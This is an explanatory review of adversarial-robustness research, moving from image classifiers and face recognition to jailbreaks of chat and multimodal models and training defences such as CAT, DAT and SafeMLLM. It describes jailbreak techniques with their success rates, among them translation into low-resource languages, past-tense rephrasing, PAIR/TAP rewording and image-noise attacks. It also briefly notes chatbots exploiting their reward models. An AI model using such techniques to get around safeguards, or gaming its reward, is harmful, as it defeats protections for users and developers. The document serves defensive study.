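Adversarial training with either norm helped against every attack, but hardly at all against kaleidoscope and Gabor. People could still recognise the attacked images, labelling 91.2% of them correctly in a multiple-choice test, compared with 95.4% of clean images.

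Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline, as Kang and colleagues had suggested. But in this table, the advantage of ℓ2 training comes entirely from the JPEG attack. Over the other seven attacks, the ℓ∞ network averages 10.4% and the ℓ2 network averages 10.2%.

The benefit also depends on whether the effects are optimised to cause errors. Norm training helped against worst-case snow and wood grain, but when Kaufmann and colleagues used the same effects without optimising them, it lowered accuracy from 55.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to 43.2% for the ℓ2 network and 40.6% for the ℓ∞ network.

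Transfer was much larger on CIFAR-10, where ℓ∞ training raised the score on the corresponding benchmark from 7.4% to 39.8%. A method that learns to generate training noise for several norms raised it to 51.1%. Training on more kinds of noise therefore also helped against attacks not defined by a norm bound. Adding PixMix, which blends training images with synthetic patterns, raised another ℓ∞-trained network's score from 41.4% to 47.4%.

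Some newer networks do well on ImageNet-UA without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large scores 19.2%, although an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255 reduces its accuracy to zero. Adversarial training still helps a modern design, since an earlier ConvNeXt scores 9.7% without it and 22.3% after ℓ∞ training. The highest score is 27.7%, for DINOv2, a large network that learned mostly from unlabelled images. That figure may be too high because the ImageNet-UA attacks rely on PGD, which overstated DINOv2's robustness in another test. DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under a PGD attack on its pixels, but zero under the stronger AutoAttack.

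### Later evidence from pretrained networks and larger budgets

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines how robustness transfers in networks pretrained on large image collections. It adversarially fine-tuned 40 such networks on six small datasets, using ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255, then tested them on 23 perturbation types: four attacks for each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, and eleven common corruptions such as blur and snow.

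The best combination was a convolutional network pretrained on labelled images and then trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a model's predictions on clean and attacked versions of an image. Its accuracy averaged 66% across the six datasets and five test categories (clean images, attacks under the three norms, and the corruptions). On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, its accuracy exceeded 80% in every category.

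These are strong results for training on a single norm. The study also presents an average rank correlation of 0.795 between categories (0.850 for large networks and 0.611 for small ones) as a sign of consistent robustness. This correlation suggests that a training set-up that ranks well in one category tends to rank well in others, but a network could keep its rank and still lose most of its accuracy under a new attack. All the networks received adversarial training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the ℓ∞ noise from that of pretraining.

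Robustness can also fail to carry over to a larger budget in the same norm, as the 2017 MNIST network showed. In *TIMA*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an older method, TeCoA, to train CLIP on ℓ∞ noise of 1/255. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with captions. The trained model's average accuracy over 14 datasets was 28.0% under attack at that budget but 8.35% at 8/255, barely above the 6.57% of CLIP without adversarial training.

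Their own method, TIMA, used the same training budget but averaged 32.69% at 1/255 and 21.65% at 8/255. Ma and colleagues had found that a larger attack moves an image towards a wrong caption by a fairly stable extra amount. TIMA therefore trains the model to score the right caption above wrong ones by a margin, which is wider when two captions have similar meanings. It also spreads the captions' embeddings apart. These averages come from PGD rather than a stronger attack, but they suggest that poor transfer to larger budgets depends partly on how the model is trained.

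*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) instead uses one network that receives the attack budget as an extra input. On CIFAR-10, networks trained separately at single budgets lost much of their accuracy when the test budget differed. The new network lost less accuracy, even when it received the wrong budget.

### Semantic changes to faces

The ImageNet-UA attacks mostly add patterns or distortions. A semantic attack can instead change the picture's content, for example by making a face look older or turning it slightly. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied such changes in face recognition, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person.

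The BoundStyle attack uses StyleGAN3, an image generator that represents each face by a list of numbers called a latent code. PGD searches for a change to the code, within an ℓ2 budget β, that makes the recogniser reject a true match. The most common directions of change correspond to recognisable edits, including ageing, lighting and head pose.

StyleAT, the matching defence, fine-tunes a recogniser on unaltered faces, faces edited by a fast three-step version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with added ℓ∞ noise of up to 24/255. Shapira and colleagues tested it against BoundStyle and DiffPrivate, an attack that uses a different kind of image generator and was not part of the training. They also trained a version without the ℓ∞ noise. The table shows the share of 216 true matches that a ResNet recogniser still accepted.

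| Attack and budget | Undefended | Edited faces only | Edited faces and ℓ∞ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 1 | 93.5% | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

Adding ℓ∞ noise changed the results against BoundStyle by about one percentage point in either direction. One point is about two pairs of photographs, so the test found no clear harm but could easily have missed a small one.

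The ℓ∞ noise helped considerably against DiffPrivate. At the largest budget, training on edited faces alone raised accuracy by about four points, and adding the noise raised it by another nine. Shapira and colleagues explain this by showing that DiffPrivate adds fine pixel noise along with its visible edits. JPEG compression and similar filters weaken DiffPrivate substantially but hardly affect BoundStyle, and DiffPrivate's changes contain more fine detail than BoundStyle's. Most of StyleAT's gain against this unseen attack at high budgets therefore seems to come from the part of the attack that resembles ordinary ℓ∞ noise.

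They conclude that ℓ∞-style robustness does not extend to large, smooth edits. Their evidence is indirect because they did not train a recogniser on ℓ∞ noise alone. Instead, they tested an existing defence that trains on adversarial patches. This defence improved accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 17 points but reduced it against BoundStyle by up to six.

StyleAT's gains were uneven. On a second dataset, VGG-Face, it improved the ResNet recogniser's accuracy by less than one point against either attack at its largest budget. Some edits may also have changed the faces enough that the original identity was no longer the right answer. In a study with 181 participants, people recognised about 85% of unedited matches, 65% after BoundStyle edits with a budget of 1, and 33% with a budget of 3.

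### Swapped words and inserted text

Language models that score text allow a similar comparison between attacks. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers. They made small edits to bad texts, such as misspelling words or swapping tokens, until the model preferred them to good ones. In a separate test, they inserted unrelated sentences into good texts, which should never raise the score, and counted how often it rose.

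The table shows the average number of edits a token-swapping attack needed and the success rate of inserted sentences. A higher edit count means a more robust model. An attack that failed after 512 edits counts as 512.

| Training | Reranker: edits needed | Reranker: insertions that succeed | Reward model: edits needed | Reward model: insertions that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 21.1% | 94 | 2.33% |
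| Token swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 258 | 2.04% |
| Embedding noise | 76 | 20.1% | 123 | 1.99% |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.20% | 142 | 0.03% |
| Combined | 151 | 0.32% | 272 | 0.03% |

Training on token swaps also helped against misspellings and against swaps chosen by a different method. Training with embedding noise gave similar but smaller gains. Neither method reliably helped against inserted sentences, although stronger embedding noise did help retrievers. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated the vulnerability of rerankers and reward models to such insertions, but made rerankers slightly easier to fool with token swaps.

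The combined method, which combines misspellings, token swaps, embedding noise and inserted text, gave the broadest protection, usually with little or no loss of ordinary performance, but most of the editing attacks still succeeded eventually. Tamber and colleagues allowed many edits because smaller limits make models look more robust than they are.

They also tested the combined method against an adversary that nobody had designed: a chatbot in training, which may learn to exploit the mistakes of its reward model. Chatbots trained with the more robust reward models drifted less from their starting point. Another language model judged their answers better than those of chatbots trained with the ordinary reward model in about 46% of comparisons and worse in 39% to 43%, with the rest tied. The advantage is small but statistically significant.

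### What separates the cases

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training a malware detector on norm-bounded noise didn't consistently help against MalGuise, an attack that alters a program file while preserving its structure, and that training on MalGuise gave no protection against the noise. The paper attributes this to the noise altering every pixel of the image that represents the file, while MalGuise alters only a few parts.

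Similarity of form explains many of the results. Training on token swaps helps against other small edits, and training on ℓ∞ noise helps against DiffPrivate, which also contains noise. But similarity doesn't explain why training on ℓ1 noise protects against ℓ∞ noise on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST, or why training on inserted text protects reward models, but not rerankers, against token swaps.

Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task suggests that robustness carries over when the features a model learns to rely on also resist the new attack. These features depend on the data, the model and the perturbation budget as well as the training perturbation. MNIST's black backgrounds, for example, let a network resist ℓ∞ noise by thresholding pixel values, but this doesn't stop an attacker who can change a few pixels a lot. Developers can rarely identify these features in advance, so they have to test each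 model separately against each kind of attack.

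## Why can rewording a request defeat training on embedding noise?

Embedding noise leaves a request's tokens in place, but rewording replaces them and often changes their number and order, so the new version can be far from the old one by any norm. *AdversariaLLM* (Beyer, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2025), a toolbox for testing language models, points out that distance limits have no natural counterpart for text, because a realistic attacker can type almost anything. The toolbox instead measures an attack's effort in queries, time and computation.

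*MixAT* reports that training the chat model Llama3-8B with CAT, the embedding-noise method, cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%. But the training gave no protection against PAIR and TAP, which both use another language model to reword requests. PAIR's success rate was 67.5% before training and 70% after, and TAP's was 47.5% both times. Training cut the success rate of a third rewording attack, which uses persuasive paraphrases, only from 45% to 30%.

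### Translation and changes of tense

Even very simple rewording can defeat ordinary safety training in the same way. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into twelve languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the English originals but with 53% of the Zulu versions. It complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of four low-resource languages (languages with little text available for training), compared with 11% for four high-resource languages, including Mandarin and Arabic. The rates for Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%) were lower than for Zulu, but about two thirds of GPT-4's answers in those languages were too unclear to classify, so the lower rates don't indicate better safety training.

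Changing a request to the past tense can also get past a model's refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rephrased 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 attempts at each. The success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%, and was 57% with a single attempt. When one judge model scored both attacks, the past tense worked on 65% of the requests, while strings that GCG had optimised against another model worked on only 1%. Rephrasing worked less well on topics such as harassment, where telltale words tend to remain after the tense changes. This suggests that the refusals depended partly on individual words.

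One of the models, R2D2, had been adversarially trained on GCG's optimised token strings, but this didn't protect it against requests reworded in ordinary grammatical sentences. Its failure rate rose from 23% to 98%, or from 21% to 56% under a stricter judge.

Developers can easily repair this weakness once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero, but over-refusal on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. With 2% refusals, the attack still worked 24% of the time and over-refusal was 6%.

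Andriushchenko and Flammarion also cite evidence that refusal training in English carries over to other languages. This seems to contradict Yong and colleagues, but the GPT-4 results suggest that this transfer happens mainly in high-resource languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's untested explanation is that models represent a concept similarly in different languages but represent past and present tense differently. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and neither study included a model trained on embedding noise.

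### Empirical and population robust risk

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) argues that adversarial training fails on reworded requests because its training prompts cover too little of natural language. Two of the researchers had helped develop CAT.

Their argument starts from the worst-case loss on a prompt, which they call the robust loss. Two averages of this loss matter:

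- The empirical robust risk is the average over the prompts and responses in the training set.
- The population robust risk is the average over all the prompts and responses that occur in natural language, weighted by how common they are.

For safety training, Hu and colleagues restrict both averages to harmful responses. A prompt matters only because it might trigger such a response, so a reworded prompt does not have to keep the exact meaning of the original.

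Developers want a low population risk but can only minimise the empirical risk, and the population risk can stay high for two reasons. The attack program may fail to find the worst noise near a training prompt, which Hu and colleagues call adversarial optimisation error. The training set may also leave out kinds of prompt that people could write, which they call approximation error.

Suppose people make a harmful request in plain English 70% of the time, in the past tense 20% of the time and in another language 10% of the time. The model's robust losses on these versions are 0, 1 and 2, so the population risk is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. If the training set contains only the plain English version, the empirical risk is zero, and a better search for noise around the plain prompts would not reveal the losses on the other two versions.

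Hu and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of harmful prompt. Model-specific prompts, such as GCG strings, exploit a peculiarity of one model and usually fail on others. Data-specific prompts would plausibly precede a harmful response in ordinary text. Models learn from much the same text, so these prompts tend to work on many of them.

Earlier results in *MixAT* fit this distinction. PAIR and TAP prompts written against a noise-trained Zephyr-7B also worked on a noise-trained Llama3-8B for 45% and 47.5% of requests, respectively. GCG strings made against the same Zephyr model never worked on the Llama model.

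### Distributional adversarial training

Distributional adversarial training (DAT) aims to reduce both errors by generating many different prompts and adding noise to each. The generator has to start from a harmful response and produce prompts that might have led to it. Ordinary language models are poorly suited to this because they write from left to right. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can keep a response fixed and fill in the prompt.

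1. For each of 100 harmful behaviours from the HarmBench training set, a diffusion model called LLaDA generates 1,000 prompts that fit a harmful response.
2. The model that is to be trained answers these prompts, and a judge model scores the answers. The program keeps the 16 prompts per behaviour that led to the most harmful answers, or 1,600 in total.
3. The program searches for the worst embedding noise around each of these prompts, and the model learns to refuse the perturbed versions.

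Training minimises

average over generated prompts of max over noise [log p(harmful answer) − log p(refusal)] + λ × (change on ordinary prompts)

where both probabilities are conditional on the perturbed prompt. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers to ordinary prompts and the trained model's, and λ sets how heavily it counts. It replaces CAT's term for ordinary conversations. Hu and colleagues also removed CAT's cut-offs on the safety terms, and made both changes to the version of CAT that they used for comparison.

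MixAT also adds noise around reworded requests, but it draws the rewordings from 40 persuasion strategies. DAT instead uses a diffusion model, so the variety of its rewordings depends on what that model can generate. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the model's output was considerably more diverse than that of GCG or random edits.

### The 2Mε bound

Hu and colleagues prove that the risk on the diffusion model's prompts is close to the population risk if the diffusion model is accurate enough. They assume that the robust loss always lies between −M and M. They also assume that the distribution of generated prompts for a harmful response differs from the true distribution by at most ε, averaged over harmful responses. Then

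|population robust risk − robust risk on generated prompts| ≤ 2Mε

Here ε is the generator's inaccuracy, not the radius of the noise. It is a total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each prompt. The proof uses the fact that if two distributions are ε apart, the averages of any quantity between −M and M differ by at most 2Mε. This holds for each harmful response, so it also holds on average over those responses.

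In the example above, suppose the generator produces 80% plain prompts, 15% in the past tense and 5% in another language. The total variation distance is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.10. With M = 2, the bound is 2 × 2 × 0.10 = 0.4. The risk on generated prompts is 0.25 and the population risk is 0.4, so the actual gap is 0.15. For the training set of only plain English prompts, the distance is 0.3, the bound is 1.2 and the gap is 0.4.

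The theorem gives no numerical guarantee for the trained models, because Hu and colleagues did not measure ε and nobody knows the true distribution of harmful prompts. The theorem requires a bounded loss, and theirs was unbounded. Clipping the loss would meet this requirement, but they had removed the cut-offs that did something similar. They also trained on the most effective 16 of every 1,000 generated prompts, which have a different distribution from the one in the theorem.

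Population risk has a more basic problem that even a perfect generator would not fix. It weights each prompt's loss by how common the prompt is, but attackers choose their prompts. In the example, the model's loss is 2 against an attacker who always translates, however low the average is. A rare kind of rewording adds little to the population risk and may still work every time.

### Any-attack success rates

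Hu and colleagues tested DAT with five attacks on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The training requests came from a different collection. Two of the attacks were GCG and PAIR. The third tried 1,000 random variations of each request, with letters scrambled within words, capitalisation changed and characters altered. The fourth submitted each unaltered request 1,000 times, and the fifth used a set of 1,024 prompts from a diffusion model.

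Their main measure is the any-attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attack works. *MixAT* had introduced it for language models as "At Least One". It represents an attacker who tries every available attack, and it can reveal weaknesses that an average over attacks would hide. The rate is at least as high as that of the strongest single attack, and adding an attack can never lower it, so two any-attack rates are comparable only if they cover the same attacks.

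The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Random edits | Repeated request | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
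| Llama3-8B, MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Llama3-8B, diffusion prompts without noise | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-8B, DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 45 | 98 | 27 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, CAT | 9 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT with GCG | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

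CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama3-8B from 39% to 4%, but 88% of the requests still succeeded with at least one attack. The share was 94% for both latent adversarial training and circuit breakers, which act on a model's internal representations. DAT reduced that share to 36% on Llama3-8B and 18% on Qwen2.5-14B.

The results for MixAT show how much the choice of attacks matters. *MixAT* reports any-attack rates of 15% on Llama3-8B and 5% on Qwen2.5-14B for the version trained partly on GCG. Hu and colleagues measured 77% and 75%. The two papers used different requests and judges, but the diffusion prompts account for nearly all of the failures in the later test. The success rates of the other four attacks add up to only 10% on one model and 7% on the other.

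### How much of the gain extends to unseen attacks?

DAT trains on prompts generated by a diffusion model, and the strongest test attack generates its prompts by the same method. The test requests differ from the training requests, so the model did more than memorise its training prompts, but the test doesn't measure robustness to an unseen kind of attack.

A fairer comparison would leave out the diffusion prompts. Hu and colleagues don't report an any-attack rate for the other four attacks, but it must lie between the highest of the four success rates and their sum. On Llama3-8B, that range is 13% to 17% for CAT and 8% to 18% for DAT, so neither is clearly better. On Qwen2.5-14B, it is 14% to 34% for CAT and 5% to 8% for DAT. DAT is clearly better there, but its training on that model used 40 steps of noise search to CAT's 20, which may explain some of the advantage. MixAT's range is 4%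 to 10% on Llama3-8B and 5% to 7% on Qwen2.5-14B, so the results for these four attacks don't show that DAT is better than MixAT.

PAIR is the only one of the four attacks that rewords requests freely. Its success rate was five points lower with DAT than with CAT on Llama3-8B, a difference of only five requests, and 14 points lower on Qwen2.5-14B. PAIR was also fairly weak in this test. It succeeded 30% of the time against the original Llama3-8B, compared with 67.5% in *MixAT*, so a low rate here is weaker evidence of how a model would cope with a determined attacker who rewords requests.

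None of the attacks in Hu and colleagues' paper or its appendix translates a request or deliberately changes its tense. The paper opens by describing how both changes can defeat safety training, but it cites this evidence from Yong and colleagues and from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who did not test CAT. It is therefore unknown how often translation or the past tense defeats a model trained on embedding noise, and whether DAT helps.

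The diffusion prompts expose a widely shared weakness. Prompts made against Llama3-8B also worked on five other models, two of them with special safety training, and succeeded far more often than GCG strings or random edits. DAT greatly reduces this weakness, but to show that it protects against rewordings in general, researchers would need to test it on prompts from a different source, such as human translators or another kind of generator.

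### Why a small noise radius doesn't explain the failure

Hu and colleagues set the noise radius to infinity (ten million, in practice) for both CAT and DAT and limited only the number of search steps. CAT still failed against 88% and 92% of the diffusion attacks on the two models, so its failure can't be explained by a radius too small to reach a reworded request.

Rewording can also make a request longer. Training on embedding noise perturbs only the tokens already in the request, so it cannot produce a version with more tokens, however large the noise radius.

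The limited search is another obstacle. With an infinite radius, the perturbation set contains every request of the same length, including rewordings and translations. A model that learned to refuse at the worst point in this set would be safe against all of them, but the search takes only 20 steps from a plainly worded request and stops at one harmful point, which need not resemble any sentence. A model can learn to refuse at such points without learning to refuse a paraphrase.

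This also makes Hu and colleagues' two errors harder to separate. A missing paraphrase is a gap in the training data when the radius is small, but when the radius is infinite, the perturbation set includes any paraphrase of the same length, so missing one is also a failure of the search. DAT's generated prompts can help in either case because they give the search more starting points.

Hu and colleagues found that removing the limit on perturbation size was not enough. They did not compare different radii, so their results don't show whether a small radius would have made CAT better or worse.

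### What the generated prompts and the noise each contribute

Training on the diffusion prompts without noise gave the best result against diffusion attacks, which succeeded on 23% of requests. But random edits still worked on 88% of requests and GCG on 20%. Adding noise cut these two rates to zero and 8%, while the rate for diffusion attacks rose to 32%. Noise therefore protects mainly against small or optimised changes, and varied prompts protect against natural-sounding rewordings. At least one attack worked on 88% of requests when training used only noise or only varied prompts, and on 36% when it used both.

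Training on more generated prompts also lowered the success rate of diffusion attacks on Llama3-8B, from 54% with 1 prompt per behaviour to 22% with 16. The main results give a higher rate, 32%, for the same number of prompts. A greater tendency to refuse may account for some of the difference, because the models in this experiment answered only about 40% of harmless requests, compared with 46.4% in the main results. Hu and colleagues take the steady fall in attack success as support for their theorem, since more samples should approximate natural language better. Attack success could also fall if the model were simply learning to recognise the output of this kind of generator.

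The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Among models with equal over-refusal, one trained on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, while one trained on the 16 least effective resisted 39%. One trained on a single highly effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%. The least effective prompts mostly failed even against the original model, so training on them had little to correct.

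### Over-refusal

The harmless requests in the table are the 250 in XSTest. Llama3-8B answered 165 of them before adversarial training and 116 after either CAT or DAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the number fell from 187 to 136 with CAT and to 116 with DAT, so DAT's greater robustness on that model came with more over-refusal. General knowledge declined much less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, DAT left the score of Llama3-8B almost unchanged and lowered that of Qwen2.5-14B from 78.9% to 77.3%.

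These over-refusal figures are comparable only within the study. The original Llama3-8B answered 98% of the XSTest requests in *MixAT*, but 66% in this study. *AdversariaLLM*, which Hu and colleagues used for their attacks, warns that a different system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) can change how cautious a trained model appears.

Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and over-refusal. Hu and colleagues trained several versions of Llama3-8B with different values of λ and different numbers of search steps. At similar levels of over-refusal, DAT-trained models resisted more diffusion attacks than models trained with CAT or MixAT. When a DAT-trained model answered nearly as many harmless requests as the original model, it was only about as robust as models trained with the earlier methods. This comparison, too, measures robustness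 only against diffusion prompts, the kind of attack used in DAT training.

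## Does training against attacks in one modality protect the others?

Many chat models now accept images as well as text, and some accept audio and video. Researchers call each kind of input a modality. In a cross-modal attack, an input in one modality changes how the model handles input in another. For example, a picture containing computed noise can make a model comply with a typed request it would otherwise refuse.

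### How an image reaches the language model

LLaVA, an open model that appears in many of these experiments, has three parts:

1. A vision encoder, taken from CLIP, turns the image into a list of vectors.
2. A projection layer converts these vectors into the form of word embeddings.
3. A language model reads the converted vectors together with the embeddings of the typed text, and writes the answer.

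The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA turns an image into 576 vectors, which the language model processes like tokens even though they don't have to match anything in its vocabulary. An attacker can therefore change pixels to produce vectors as unnatural as those in embedding-noise training, using gradients through the whole model to find the right changes. Each added modality usually brings another encoder, with weaknesses that training on typed requests may not address.

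### Robust vision encoders

Earlier defences for such models mostly retrained the vision encoder alone. FARE trains CLIP's encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one. Developers can then swap it into an existing model without retraining the rest. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that staying so close to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become. They took encoders adversarially trained on a web-scale set of captioned images, and trained LLaVA's projection layer and language model to work with them.

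They also tried adversarial training within LLaVA. A three-step attack changed each pixel value by up to 4/255 to make the right answer less likely, and they trained the projection layer and language model to answer correctly despite it, keeping the encoder fixed.

The table shows average results on two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones, and higher is better. The attack has a budget of 8/255 and includes several attempts to spoil each answer.

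| Vision encoder | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked (CIDEr) | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| Original CLIP, with adversarial training in LLaVA | 54.8 | under 1 | 36.6% | under 1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Robust classifier trained only on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Robust encoder trained on web-scale data | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
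| The same, with adversarial training in LLaVA | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Malik and colleagues report gains of 28 CIDEr points and 11.7 percentage points over earlier defences. These gains, measured against FARE, come from the web-scale encoder with ordinary training of the other parts. Adversarial training in LLaVA added a further 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points. The amount and kind of data probably matter more than freedom from FARE's constraint, because the ImageNet classifier was also free of it and did worse than FARE. (That classifier is a smaller network, which may explain part of the difference.)

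With the original CLIP encoder, adversarial training in LLaVA nearly halved the clean caption score and did not improve robustness. Scores under the strongest attack were already close to zero, but under a weaker attack at the same budget, the training lowered the caption score from 5.1 to 1.8 and question-answering accuracy from 12.5% to 5.9%.

Two other experiments suggest that these attacks act mainly through the encoder. In the first, images computed to fool the CLIP version of LLaVA barely affected a version with a robust encoder, although both used the same language model. In the second, Malik and colleagues gave LLaVA both a robust encoder and the original CLIP encoder. Under the weaker attack, this model scored 10.9 on one captioning dataset, compared with 75.6 for the robust encoder alone and 8.4 for CLIP alone. Adding the robust encoder therefore gave little protection when the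 attacker could still exploit CLIP.

The robust encoders also helped against an attack with a different goal. Malik and colleagues paired noisy images with about 1,200 text prompts chosen to elicit toxic language. With a noise budget of 16/255, the original model gave 573 toxic answers, the FARE version 274 and the best robust version 196. At 128/255, half the range of pixel values, the counts were 541, 626 and 261. None of the models had trained on this task, and the budgets were far larger than the 4/255 used in training. The prompts probably account for some of the remaining toxic answers. But all of these attacks make norm-bounded changes to an image, so the results show transfer to new goals and larger budgets only within one modality.

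Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no training. They added random noise to each image before the model saw it, which raised the scores of the ordinary CLIP version from near zero to roughly those of robust models. Computed noise is fragile, and the random noise partly undoes its effect. The similarity between an attacked image's features and those of the clean image rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence still helped when the attacker knew about it and optimised the attack over many random versions of the noise. However, Malik and colleagues say that the benefit doesn't extend to fully adaptive attackers, and describe the method as a practical defence against attackers who don't know what happens to the image. (Purification, a related approach, uses a generative model to clean the input.)

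### Readable text in images

A typographic attack places readable words in an image, such as a label on an object that gives the wrong name. Black letters on a white background change pixel values by the full 255 steps, so the altered image is far outside any norm ball used in training. People can see the words but still recognise the object.

CLIP is vulnerable to misleading words in images because it learned to read from captioned pictures. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) added such words to photographs to find where CLIP processes them. A linear classifier could identify the added word from the last layer's output more than 99% of the time. Information about the object builds up gradually from layer to layer, but information about the word appears abruptly in the second half of the network. Attention heads gather information from different parts of the image, and a few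 in that half concentrate on regions that contain text.

Hufe and colleagues' defence ranks the model's attention heads by the share of attention they give to text. It then goes down the list and switches off each head whose removal improves accuracy on images with misleading words, stopping before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point. It needs no training and switches off at most about a tenth of the heads. Accuracy rose by up to 22 points on a set of ImageNet photographs with misleading words. The defence works by making the model worse at reading, so they recommend it only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of recognising text. It would not suit a model that has to read documents or road signs.

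FARE's objective gives little reason to expect that robustness to pixel noise also protects against misleading words in an image. FARE trains a new encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's embeddings of clean images, and it treats an image with a word on it as clean. An encoder that did this perfectly would be misled by the word whenever CLIP was.

The robust encoders may also give some accidental protection, because a model that reads less well may overlook some misleading words. On TextVQA, a test of questions about text in photographs, LLaVA answered 42.9% correctly with the original CLIP encoder, 39.0% with the web-scale robust encoder and 31.0% with FARE. Any protection gained this way would trade away reading ability, as Dyslexify does deliberately.

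### SafeMLLM: one kind of noise against six attacks

The strongest evidence for cross-modal protection comes from *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2025). Its method, SafeMLLM, trains the model to refuse harmful requests but never perturbs an image. Instead, it places eight extra embeddings before the request, where an image would go, and eight after it, where an attacker might append text.

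1. The program adjusts the sixteen embeddings for 40 steps to make the model more likely to begin an agreeing answer.
2. It then fixes the embeddings and updates the projection layer and language model to make a refusal more likely. The same update trains the model on ordinary questions about images.

The vision encoder stays unchanged. For each harmful request, the safety part of the update minimises

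−log p(refusal) − λ log σ(log p(refusal) − log p(agreement))

where both probabilities are conditional on the request and the extra embeddings, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and λ is 0.1. The attack minimises the same expression with refusal and agreement exchanged.

The second term compares the log probabilities of the two answers, agreement and refusal. Before multiplication by λ, it is 2.13 if agreement's is higher by 2, and 0.13 if refusal's is higher by 2. It approaches zero as refusal becomes much more likely, so it can't grow without limit as the corresponding term in CAT can. When Yin and colleagues removed this term from both steps, the success rate of one image attack rose from zero to 23% on one model and 18% on another.

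Yin and colleagues tested six open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The table shows average attack success rates. For R2D2 and CAT, they trained only the language model, on text, and then reconnected it to the vision encoder.

| Attack | What it changes | Original | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Image noise | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA | Image noise | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
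| GCG | Text | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | Readable text in an image | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Picture with readable text | 16.5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

ImgJP and VAA could change the pixels by any amount, and the attackers had full access to the trained models, so these attacks are harder tests than attacks confined to a small norm ball.

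The results for CAT are the most direct evidence on transfer, because its training involved no images. CAT cut the success rates of the two image-noise attacks by 69% and 87%, about as much as those of the two text attacks (84% and 68%). It cut the success rates of the two attacks that put readable text in images by only about half. These figures are averages, and the results varied widely between models. On the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, CAT reduced ImgJP's success rate only from 65% to 50%.

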